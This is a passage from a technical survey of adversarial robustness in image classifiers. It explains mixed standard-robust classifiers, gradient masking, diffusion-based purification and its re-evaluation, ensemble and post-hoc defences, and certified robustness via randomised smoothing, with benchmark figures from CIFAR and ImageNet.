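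It is unclear whether the asymmetric method could raise the current record. Its large gains come from convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 alone, whereas the record networks used TRADES and generated images. Waseda and colleagues also warn that the method may not apply directly to transformers, which use a different kind of normalisation.

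## Can a standard network supply the accuracy a robust one lacks?

To reduce clean errors without retraining a robust network, researchers can run a standard network alongside it and combine the two outputs. Adaptive Smoothing and MixedNUTS, the two RobustBench models with the highest clean accuracy among those with real robustness, both work this way. Choosing which network to rely on is difficult because a classifier has no information about whether someone has attacked the image. Hou and Liu's conditional network needed that information as an input, while mixed classifiers use the robust network's confidence instead.

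### Averaging two sets of probabilities

Bai, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off*, take a weighted average of the probabilities from a standard network and a robust one:

$$p_{\text{mix}}(i\,|\,x) = (1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{std}}(i\,|\,x) + \alpha\,p_{\text{rob}}(i\,|\,x)$$

where i is a class and α is the weight on the robust network. The mixture predicts the class with the highest average, and neither network needs further training.

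The robust network's weight in the mixture, α, must be at least ½. An attacker can usually make a standard network give a wrong class a probability of nearly 1, which adds almost 1 − α to that class in the mixture. The robust network can add at most α to the correct class, so if α is below ½, the wrong class can score higher even when the robust network is certain of the right answer.

With a larger α, the mixture keeps the robust network's answer if that network's margin, the gap between its two highest probabilities, is wide enough. If y is the robust network's answer and i is any other class, their mixed probabilities differ by

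$$(1-\alpha)\big[p_{\text{std}}(y)-p_{\text{std}}(i)\big] + \alpha\big[p_{\text{rob}}(y)-p_{\text{rob}}(i)\big] \;\ge\; -(1-\alpha) + \alpha m$$

where m is the robust network's smallest margin within the perturbation budget. The inequality holds because the first bracket can't be lower than −1. The right side is at least zero, so the mixture keeps answer y, when

$$m \;\ge\; \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

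The required margin is 1 at α = 0.5, 0.67 at α = 0.6, 0.25 at α = 0.8 and 0.11 at α = 0.9. No smaller margin is enough without further assumptions about the standard network, because an attacker might push the first bracket to −1.

This argument works for probabilities but not for logits. Logits have no upper limit, so an attacker could raise one of the standard network's logits enough to overwhelm any margin. In tests with two ResNet-18 networks, Bai and colleagues also found that averaging probabilities gave a better trade-off than averaging logits.

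A proven margin makes the mixture provably robust. Suppose each of the robust network's probabilities can change by at most L per unit of perturbation, and its margin on the clean image is G. An attack of size r can then reduce the margin by at most 2Lr, so the mixture keeps its answer for every attack up to

$$r = \frac{G-(1-\alpha)/\alpha}{2L}$$

With G = 0.9 and α = 0.8, this is 72% of the size the robust network alone can withstand. For most adversarially trained networks, nobody has a useful value of L, so researchers estimate the margin by attacking the network, which gives only an upper bound.

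### An example with cats and dogs

Suppose α = 0.8 and the standard network gives one class a probability of 1 and the others 0. The robust network then decides the answer only if it gives another class a probability more than 0.25 higher than it gives that one.

| Image | Standard network | Robust network | Mixture | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean cat | cat 1 | dog 0.5, cat 0.4 | cat 0.52, dog 0.40 | Cat, correct |
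| Attacked dog | cat 1 | dog 0.6, cat 0.2 | dog 0.48, cat 0.36 | Dog, correct |
| Attacked dog, smaller margin | cat 1 | dog 0.5, cat 0.4 | cat 0.52, dog 0.40 | Cat, wrong |
| Clean cat, larger margin | cat 1 | dog 0.7, cat 0.2 | dog 0.56, cat 0.36 | Dog, wrong |

The robust network misclassifies the clean cat by a margin of only 0.1, so the standard network corrects it. The robust network classifies the attacked dog correctly by a margin of 0.4, which is enough to override the standard network's mistake.

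Mixing helps only if cases like those in the other two rows are rare. In one, the mixture misclassifies an attacked dog that the robust network alone would have classified correctly. In the other, it fails to correct a clean cat that the robust network confidently misclassified. Each network also gives the same output for the clean cat in the top row as for the attacked dog with the smaller margin, so no value of α can get both right.

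### Confidence in real networks

Robust networks tend to be much less confident when they are wrong on clean images than when they are right on attacked ones. In *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023) measured this for two CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 networks, using 20-step PGD as the attack.

| Network and images | Accuracy | Average margin when right | Average margin when wrong |
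|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, clean | 95.28% | 0.982 | 0.698 |
| Standard, attacked | 0.10% | 0.602 | 0.998 |
| Robust, clean | 83.53% | 0.854 | 0.434 |
| Robust, attacked | 44.17% | 0.768 | 0.635 |

The median margins are even further apart, at 0.933 for the robust network's correct answers under attack and 0.378 for its clean mistakes. At α = 0.73 the required margin is 0.37, so a confident standard network could correct up to about half of those clean mistakes, and most of the correct answers under attack would survive.

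The standard network, by contrast, has a higher average margin when an attack has fooled it than when it correctly classifies a clean image, so its confidence can't be used to decide when to rely on it.

When α rose past 0.5, the mixture's accuracy under attack climbed quickly from near zero to more than 30%, about two-thirds of the robust network's. Raising α further added robustness, while clean accuracy fell more slowly.

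### Learning the weight for each image

Adaptive smoothing replaces the fixed α with α(x), which an additional network computes for each image. Bai and colleagues found that the better choice of network depends on the attacker's target. They attacked mixtures with different values of α, then classified the resulting images with each network separately. The robust network was more accurate for α up to 0.9967. Above that, the standard network was more accurate, because an attack aimed almost entirely at the robust network has little effect on the standard one.

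They also proved that some weighting function α(x) makes the mixture correct whenever either network is correct, provided that attacked images from different classes never coincide. This is weaker support than it sounds, because the proof sets the weight by checking which network is right, which requires the true label. Yang and colleagues had also already shown that a perfect classifier exists when classes are this well separated.

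In practice, α(x) comes from a modified ResNet-18 that takes internal features from both networks as input. Its design is based on an earlier detector of adversarial images, which other researchers had defeated by attacking the classifier and the detector together. Bai and colleagues therefore included attacks on the mixing network in its training. They kept the weights of the standard and robust networks fixed and minimised

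$$c_1 L_{\text{mix}} + c_2 L_{\text{choice}} + c_3 L_{\text{mix}} L_{\text{choice}}$$

where L_mix is the mixture's classification loss, L_choice penalises favouring the wrong network, and the constants c set their weights. L_mix alone would be misleading because robust networks generalise poorly. They get most attacked training images right, so the training set contains few cases in which the standard network would have been the better choice.

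The next table shows mixtures with three versions of the mixing network, each trained on different attacks. The robust component is a TRADES WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10 and a WideResNet-70-16 on CIFAR-100. Robust accuracy is accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Attacks used to train the mixing network | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust component alone | 84.92% | 53.09% | 69.17% | 36.98% |
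| PGD without access to the mixing network | 92.05% | 40.04% | 83.99% | 23.54% |
| PGD with full access | 92.07% | 40.02% | 83.96% | 26.37% |
| The two PGD-style attacks in AutoAttack | 91.51% | 42.78% | 80.90% | 32.94% |

Robust accuracy depends heavily on the attacks used in training, especially on CIFAR-100, where the strongest attacks raise it by more than nine points compared with the weakest. Even with the strongest attacks, the CIFAR-10 mixture gains 6.6 points of clean accuracy and loses 10.3 points of robust accuracy. The WideResNet-34-10 that Waseda and colleagues trained by separating clean and attacked images is a better model for most purposes. It is a single network, and its clean accuracy is only 1.5 points lower than the mixture's, while its robust accuracy is 11 points higher.

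### Three parameters in place of a network

Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, returned to a fixed α and changed the networks' confidence instead. They make the standard network's output one-hot, so that it is no more confident under attack than on clean images. They then transform the robust network's logits to widen the difference between its confident and unconfident answers:

$$M(z) = s\cdot\mathrm{sgn}(u)\,|u|^{p}, \qquad u = \mathrm{GELU}\big(\mathrm{LN}(z)+c\big)$$

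LN rescales each image's logits to have mean zero and variance one. Adding the negative constant c lowers them, and the smooth function GELU flattens negative values towards zero. The power p enlarges values above 1 and shrinks those below 1, and s sets the overall scale. On CIFAR-10 the chosen values are s = 5, p = 4 and c = −1.1. With p = 4, u = 2 becomes 16, while u = 0.5 becomes about 0.06. The transformation changes the robust network's confidence but almost never its answer.

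A search chooses the parameters as follows.

1. Attack the robust network on 1,000 images and record its smallest margins.
2. For each of 512 combinations of s, p and c, find the margin that 98.5% of its correct answers under attack exceed. Setting (1 − α)/α equal to this margin fixes α.
3. Choose the combination for which the fewest clean mistakes exceed that margin.

The search takes less than ten seconds on a laptop, although the attack takes about an hour on one graphics processor for CIFAR-100. Users can therefore replace 98.5% with another target to change the balance between clean and robust accuracy without retraining. The 1,000 images come from the test set, but this doesn't seem to have inflated the results. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 95.20% on those images and 95.18% on the rest.

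On a 1,000-image sample of CIFAR-100, a plain mixture had 77.6% clean and 39.9% robust accuracy. The transformation in MixedNUTS raised these to 82.8% and 41.6%.

### How much clean accuracy does mixing add?

The strongest mixtures combine a leading robust network with a large standard one. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the standard component is a ResNet-152 pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 figures for the mixtures and their robust components match those on the RobustBench list.

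| Mixture | Clean, standard component | Clean, robust component | Clean, mixture | Robust, robust component | Robust, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive smoothing, CIFAR-10 | 98.50% | 93.25% | 95.23% | 70.69% | 68.06% |
| MixedNUTS, CIFAR-10 | 98.50% | 93.27% | 95.19% | 71.07% | 69.71% |
| Adaptive smoothing, CIFAR-100 | 91.38% | 75.22% | 85.21% | 42.67% | 38.72% |
| MixedNUTS, CIFAR-100 | 91.38% | 75.22% | 83.08% | 42.67% | 41.80% |
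| MixedNUTS, ImageNet | 86.18% | 78.92% | 81.48% | 59.56% | 58.50% |

On CIFAR-10, Bai and colleagues report that MixedNUTS makes 28.53% fewer errors on clean images than its robust component alone, but 4.70% more under attack. These percentages make the trade-off look more favourable than it is, because the robust component makes over four times as many errors under attack as on clean images. Out of 10,000 test images, MixedNUTS makes 192 fewer errors on clean images and 136 more under attack.

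The trade-off is much better on CIFAR-100, where MixedNUTS gains 7.86 points of clean accuracy and loses 0.87 points of robust accuracy. The standard component can add more there because its clean accuracy is 16 points higher than the robust component's, compared with about five points higher on CIFAR-10. Adaptive smoothing gains 9.99 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 but loses 3.95 points of robust accuracy.

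### Is the gain due to the larger model?

A mixture contains two networks, so some of its advantage might come from its larger size. Bai and colleagues tested this with WideResNet-34-10 networks trained with TRADES. They built MixedNUTS from a standard network (β = 0) and a robust one (β = 6), and compared it with single networks trained at β = 0.1 and β = 0.3. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the mixture had a better trade-off between clean and robust accuracy than any of the single networks.

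The researchers then trained a larger TRADES network with as many weights and as much computation per image as the mixture. It was no better than the original WideResNet-34-10. Extra size therefore doesn't automatically help, but this is a weak test of what a single large network can achieve, because they kept the original training settings and suspected that these didn't suit the larger network. Gowal and colleagues did raise both clean and robust accuracy by enlarging a WideResNet.

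### What remains of the gap, and what does mixing cost?

On clean CIFAR-10 images, MixedNUTS closes about 37% of the accuracy gap between its robust and standard components, leaving it 3.31 points less accurate than the standard one. On CIFAR-100, it closes about 49% and remains 8.30 points behind. On ImageNet, it closes about 35% and remains 4.70 points behind.

Most of the remaining CIFAR-10 errors come from the robust component overriding a correct answer from the standard one. The mixture makes 481 clean errors and the standard component makes 150, so the standard component was right on at least 331 of the images that the mixture gets wrong. Giving the standard component more influence would correct some of these errors but also make the mixture easier to attack.

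The mixture also has to run both networks on every image. On CIFAR-10, MixedNUTS has 499.5 million weights and needs 151 billion operations per image, 25% more than its robust component alone. The increase is larger on CIFAR-100 (39%) and ImageNet (100%), because the robust component used for CIFAR-10 already needs an unusually large amount of computation. Compared with the standard ResNet-152 alone, MixedNUTS needs five times as much computation on CIFAR-10. Adaptive smoothing also runs the mixing network, which adds about 10 billion operations per image.

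### Attacks on mixed classifiers

The one-hot output in MixedNUTS has no useful gradient, so an ordinary gradient-based attack would make the model look more robust than it is. Bai and colleagues instead attacked a substitute that uses the standard network's ordinary probabilities and mostly bypasses the transformation of the robust network's logits. On CIFAR-100, the bypass lowered measured robust accuracy from 42.97% to 41.80%. It also reduced the number of images that Square Attack broke after the gradient-based attacks had failed from 12 to none, which suggests that those attacks were no longer missing weaknesses because of poor gradients.

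RobustBench measured 70.08% robust accuracy for the CIFAR-10 version of MixedNUTS using AutoAttack, and lists the researchers' own figure of 69.71% as the lowest known. It lists no lower figure from a later attack for either MixedNUTS or adaptive smoothing.

The margin condition also limits what a better attack on MixedNUTS could achieve. MixedNUTS uses an α of 0.999 on CIFAR-10, so the required margin is only 0.001. To make the mixture misclassify an image that the robust component gets right, an attack has to reduce that component's transformed margin almost to zero. Adaptive smoothing lacks this protection unless a minimum is set for α(x), because an attacker can also try to lower α(x). When Bai and colleagues added this goal to AutoAttack, the robust accuracy of their smaller CIFAR-10 mixture fell only from 42.78% to 42.66%.

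### Newer work

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) applied the same averaging formula to two mixture-of-experts models in *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts*. Each model has several subnetworks, called experts, and a router that decides how much each expert contributes. The researchers also trained the two models together and report that this improved both clean and robust accuracy compared with separate training.

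The evidence for the robust component is weak. With ResNet-18 experts, it has 77.81% clean and 69.09% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but the robust figure comes from PGD. On the undefended model, PGD against the whole model badly overestimated robustness, leaving 52.54% of images correctly classified, whereas AutoAttack left 14.25% and PGD aimed only at the experts left 3.11%.

A single network now outperforms the mixed classifiers on CIFAR-10. The ViT-L/2 that Wu, Song and colleagues adversarially trained in 2025 beats MixedNUTS by 0.57 points on clean accuracy and 5.26 points on robust accuracy, and has fewer weights. It could serve as the robust component of a new mixture. The standard ResNet-152 is only 2.74 points more accurate than the ViT-L/2 on clean images, so if MixedNUTS again closed 37% of the difference, clean accuracy would rise by about one point, to 96.8%.

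## Which claims of robustness at little cost survived stronger tests?

Mixed classifiers still need a robust network. Some other defences instead clean up each image before passing it to an unmodified standard classifier, or make a small change to a network after training. If these methods worked as first reported, they would provide robustness with little loss of clean accuracy, but most were less robust when re-tested. The robust accuracy of a well-known purification method fell from 71% to 46%, and that of an ensemble built without adversarial training fell from 62% to 11%. Re-testing has lowered the reported robustness of plain adversarial training much less. The robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network, for example, fell by less than two points.

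### How a defence can hide its weakness

A defence can make the gradient useless to an attacker even though harmful perturbations still exist within the budget. This is called gradient masking, and *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes several ways it can happen.

The gradient may be zero or wrong because part of the defence isn't smooth. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, every value between 0.6 and 0.7 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to a value of 0.68 leaves the code the same, so the gradient is zero. Adding 8/255 raises the value to 0.71 and changes the code to 1111111000. The attacker can still change the network's input, but can't use the gradient to work out how.

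Randomness in a defence can also misdirect an attack, because a direction that raises the loss on one run may not raise it on the next. In defences that process an image in many repeated steps, the gradient may become extremely small or extremely large.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences presented at a 2018 machine learning conference as robust against an attacker with full knowledge of the network. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially. The other two were forms of adversarial training.

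On CIFAR-10, at a budget of about 8/255, robust accuracy with thermometer encoding alone fell from 50% to 0% under stronger tests. When adversarial training was added, robust accuracy fell from 80% to 30%, below the 47% for adversarial training alone. PixelDefend, an early purification method, used a generative model to replace each image with a more probable one nearby. Its classifier had 95% clean accuracy, and its robust accuracy fell from 46% to 9%.

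Athalye and colleagues also list warning signs of masked gradients. A one-step attack may beat one with many steps, or random search may find errors that the gradient-based attack missed. Allowing larger changes to the images may not help the attacker, and even unlimited changes may leave some images correctly classified. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) warns that a defence can show none of these signs and still mask its gradients.

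### Purifying images with a diffusion model

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) proposed DiffPure, which needs no adversarial training and processes every image the same way, whether or not it has been attacked.

1. Add random noise to the image.
2. Use a diffusion model to remove the noise step by step.
3. Classify the result with a standard network.

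The noisy image is

$$x_{\text{noisy}} = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\epsilon$$

where ε is Gaussian noise and α falls from 1 towards 0 as the amount of noise increases. In the main CIFAR-10 setting, α is about 0.9. The noise then has a standard deviation of about 41/255 per pixel value, roughly five times the attacker's budget.

Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise makes the distributions of clean and attacked images more alike. The noise also hides the object, so clean accuracy falls as more is added. In their tests, clean accuracy was 89.02% in the main setting and 91.03% with slightly less noise. Purification therefore has its own trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness, even though the classifier never changes.

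DiffPure's reported robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 70.64% on 512 test images, with a WideResNet-28-10 as the classifier. The best WideResNet-28-10 trained without additional real images had 65.24% on the same images, with 87.50% clean accuracy. DiffPure seemed to improve both robust and clean accuracy.

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, questioned how the gradients behind this result were computed. The diffusion model runs many times per image, so computing the exact gradient takes a lot of memory. Nie and colleagues had used a method that saves memory but can be inaccurate. With a better approximation, Lee and Kim lowered DiffPure's measured robust accuracy under PGD from 74.38% to 46.84%. AutoAttack still gave 63.60%, so it overestimated the robustness of this randomised defence by at least 16.76 percentage points.

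Clean accuracy in the re-test was 90.07%, almost five points below the 94.78% that the same classifier reached without purification, and DiffPure protected fewer than half of the images. Later work supports the lower robustness figure. *ADBM* (2024) computed the full gradient and measured 90.49% clean and 45.83% robust accuracy, and *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) also describes the original robustness gains as overestimated.

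A weak attack can hide the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. GDMP, a related method, guides the purified image towards the input image to preserve detail. Lee and Kim compared two kinds of guidance with no guidance.

| Guidance in GDMP | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, earlier attack | Robust accuracy, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.70% | 75.23% | 38.44% |
| By pixel differences | 89.96% | 75.59% | 24.06% |
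| By structural similarity | 93.75% | 74.02% | 6.88% |

Guidance by structural similarity seemed to add six points of clean accuracy and lower robustness by only about one point when tested with the earlier attack. Under the stronger attack, it lowered robustness by more than 31 points. The guidance presumably restores part of the perturbation along with the detail.

Purification also failed to help networks that were already robust. Nie and colleagues had reported that combining purification with adversarial training increased robustness, but Lee and Kim found that purifying the images first lowered an adversarially trained WideResNet-70-16's accuracy under PGD from 69.03% to 58.24%. Athalye and colleagues had also found that PixelDefend added no robustness to an adversarially trained classifier.

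Some of purification's benefit survived stronger tests. Lee and Kim built an improved version that uses eight rounds of purification, starting with small amounts of noise, and combines the predictions from ten runs. With a standard WideResNet-28-10, this method reached 90.16% clean and 55.82% robust accuracy. The WideResNet-34-10 that Waseda and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 alone had similar scores, 90.06% and 54.03%, although the attacks differed. Networks trained on many generated images do better on both measures.

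In the ImageNet re-test, DiffPure with a ResNet-50 had 71.48% clean and 38.71% robust accuracy, while an adversarially trained ResNet-50 had 63.86% and 39.11%. DiffPure's clean accuracy was 7.6 points higher at nearly the same robustness. But the attack used only 20 steps, compared with 200 on CIFAR-10. Peng and colleagues' redesigned ResNet-50 reached 70.17% clean and 44.14% robust accuracy without purification. Nie and colleagues also acknowledge that DiffPure is too slow for real-time use.

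### An ensemble of resolutions and layers

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, changed the classifier but also avoided adversarial training. They started from a ResNet-152 pre-trained on ImageNet and gave it four versions of each CIFAR-10 image at once, at resolutions from 32 × 32 down to 4 × 4, with random noise, shifts and colour changes. They also trained a small classifier on each intermediate layer, because an attack that changes the last layer's prediction often doesn't change the predictions from earlier layers.

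A rule called CrossMax combines the layers' predictions. It rescales the scores so that no single layer or class can dominate, then takes a score of a set rank for each class, such as the third-highest. An attacker who fools only one or two layers should therefore have little effect.

The strongest version trained without attacks combined three of these ensembles and had 90.20% clean accuracy. Its robust accuracy was 71.88% under the version of AutoAttack meant for randomised models, close to the leaderboard record of 73.71%. The test used only 128 images, so sampling error could move the result by about eight points either way. With light adversarial training, clean accuracy was 87.00% and robust accuracy was 78.13%, which would be a record.

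Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its official code and tested it on 100 images from each dataset.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack | Robust accuracy, adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.9% | 61.8% | 10.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 64.1% | 47.9% | 13.6% |

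They broke the defence with existing techniques and traced the overestimate to the random image changes and CrossMax, both of which masked the gradients. A check had already pointed to a problem with the original attack. When they altered the model so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, the attack found one for only 60% of the images.

The first version of this re-evaluation reported robust accuracy near zero, but it contained an error. Its attack ran in up to 20 rounds and measured each round's change from the previous result instead of from the original image, so the total change could reach 160/255. Fort documented the error in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, and Zhang and colleagues corrected it. The table shows the corrected figures. Fort's preliminary test of a stronger version, with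 the correct limit, gave just over 20% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100, less than half of the original 48%.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan had also argued that a model is likely to be robust if attacks on it produce changes that people can interpret, such as cat-like features when the target is "cat". Attacks on this ensemble produce such changes even though it has little robustness, so interpretable attacks are weak evidence of robustness. The version with 78.13% robust accuracy has not been tested in the same way, because its code and weights were not public. It uses the same random changes and aggregation rule, so the figure isn't reliable evidence of a record.

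### MeanSparse and other additions to robust networks

Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, started with networks that were already robust. Their method computes each channel's mean and standard deviation over the training set. It replaces values close to the channel's mean with the mean before each activation function. For a channel with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, a threshold of a quarter of a standard deviation changes every value between 0.25 and 0.75 to 0.5. They argue that these small variations matter little for clean images but remain useful to an attacker.

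MeanSparse requires no further training of the network, and collecting the statistics it needs takes less than two minutes for a large CIFAR-10 network. It seemed to add about 1.6 points of robust accuracy to the record WideResNet-94-16 of Bartoldson and colleagues while barely changing clean accuracy.

But every value in the replaced range gives the same output, so the gradient there is zero. Amini and colleagues acknowledged that this masks gradients and ran two further tests, both on a ResNet-18 rather than the record model. MeanSparse raised robust accuracy from 57.37% to 60.30% under Square Attack, which uses no gradients, and from 51.56% to 53.56% under an attack they designed for MeanSparse.

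RobustBench lists results from stronger attacks on two MeanSparse models. It also lists them for a robust network with a neural ODE block, an earlier addition meant to move an image's features towards stable points.

| Network and addition | Clean, before → after | Robust, before | Robust, after (AutoAttack) | Robust, after (lowest known) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, MeanSparse | 93.68% → 93.60% | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
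| Redesigned WideResNet-70-16, MeanSparse | 93.27% → 93.24% | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| WideResNet-70-16, neural ODE block | 92.23% → 93.73% | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

All three additions appeared to make the network more robust under AutoAttack, but under stronger attacks all three made it less robust. The neural ODE block raised clean accuracy by 1.5 points but lowered robust accuracy by 2.4 points.

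These failures are much milder than those of DiffPure and the multi-resolution ensemble because the original networks' robustness came from adversarial training. MeanSparse itself adds almost no robustness. When it was applied to a standard ResNet-18 with 93.61% clean accuracy, the network classified only 0.01% of images correctly under attack at 8/255.

### Guarantees that no attack can lower

Certified defences avoid this problem because their robustness is proved instead of being tested with attacks. The best-known method is randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter analysed in 2019. Like DiffPure, it adds random noise, but it classifies many noisy copies of each image and takes a majority vote. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses the following procedure on CIFAR-10.

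1. Train a network on images with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ = 0.25.
2. For each test image, classify 100 noisy copies and select the most common answer.
3. Classify 10,000 more copies and count how many give that answer.
4. Use the count to calculate p, a cautious lower estimate of the answer's true share of the vote. The chance that p is too high is at most one in a thousand.
5. If p is below one half, give no answer. Otherwise, certify the answer for every perturbation with Euclidean length up to

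$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The guarantee works because a perturbation only shifts the cloud of noisy copies. If the shift is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, and the vote can't change much, whatever the direction of the attack.

If 9,000 of the 10,000 copies are classified as "cat", p is about 0.89 and R is about 0.31, so no ℓ2 perturbation shorter than 0.31 can change the answer. Certifying the image at the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 requires p to be at least 0.977. Even if all 10,000 copies agree, R is only about 0.80.

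Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly, with a guarantee that no perturbation within that radius changes the label. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy at that radius, with a small chance of being wrong because the guarantees rely on random sampling.

### The clean accuracy lost to certification

An ℓ∞ attack of 8/255 can have a Euclidean length of 1.74, far beyond the 0.80 limit in that example. With σ = 0.5, certifying an image at 1.74 requires p to be at least 99.97%. With σ = 1, about 96% is enough, but the noise's standard deviation is then as large as the difference between black and white, which leaves little of a 32 × 32 picture visible. Certifying the same images against larger perturbations requires more noise, which makes them harder to classify.

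*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 85.4% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, slightly above earlier certified methods but still 10.6 points below the 96.00% of the standard WideResNet-28-10. Its certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.75 is 44.3%, which is 5.2 to 18.2 points higher than the methods it was compared with. An adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 has 95.16% clean accuracy and 83.68% robust accuracy at a radius of 0.5, but its robust accuracy is not certified.

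The new method's certified accuracy is 12.5% at a radius of 2.0, which covers every ℓ∞ attack of 8/255. Wu and colleagues' transformer has 74.97% robust accuracy at 8/255 under AutoAttack. The 12.5% must depend on parts of the new method other than voting, because at the noise level used (σ = 0.5), even 100,000 unanimous votes would certify a radius of only about 1.9.

Other certified methods work directly with the ℓ∞ budget. They calculate bounds on the network's class scores over all permitted perturbations, and certify an image if those bounds guarantee that the correct class scores highest. RobustBench lists a five-layer network of this kind from 2020 with 32.24% provable accuracy at 8/255. The network's accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy lies between these two figures. Its clean accuracy is only 44.73%, partly because the network is small.

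Certified accuracy can look much higher when the perturbations are smaller. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports 77.0% certified accuracy on a Raspberry Pi at an ℓ1 radius of 3.0. The ℓ1 measure adds up the sizes of all the changes, so an attacker could turn one black pixel white within this limit. If the attacker instead spread the change evenly over the image, each value could change by only about 0.25/255, roughly a thirtieth of the usual ℓ∞ limit.
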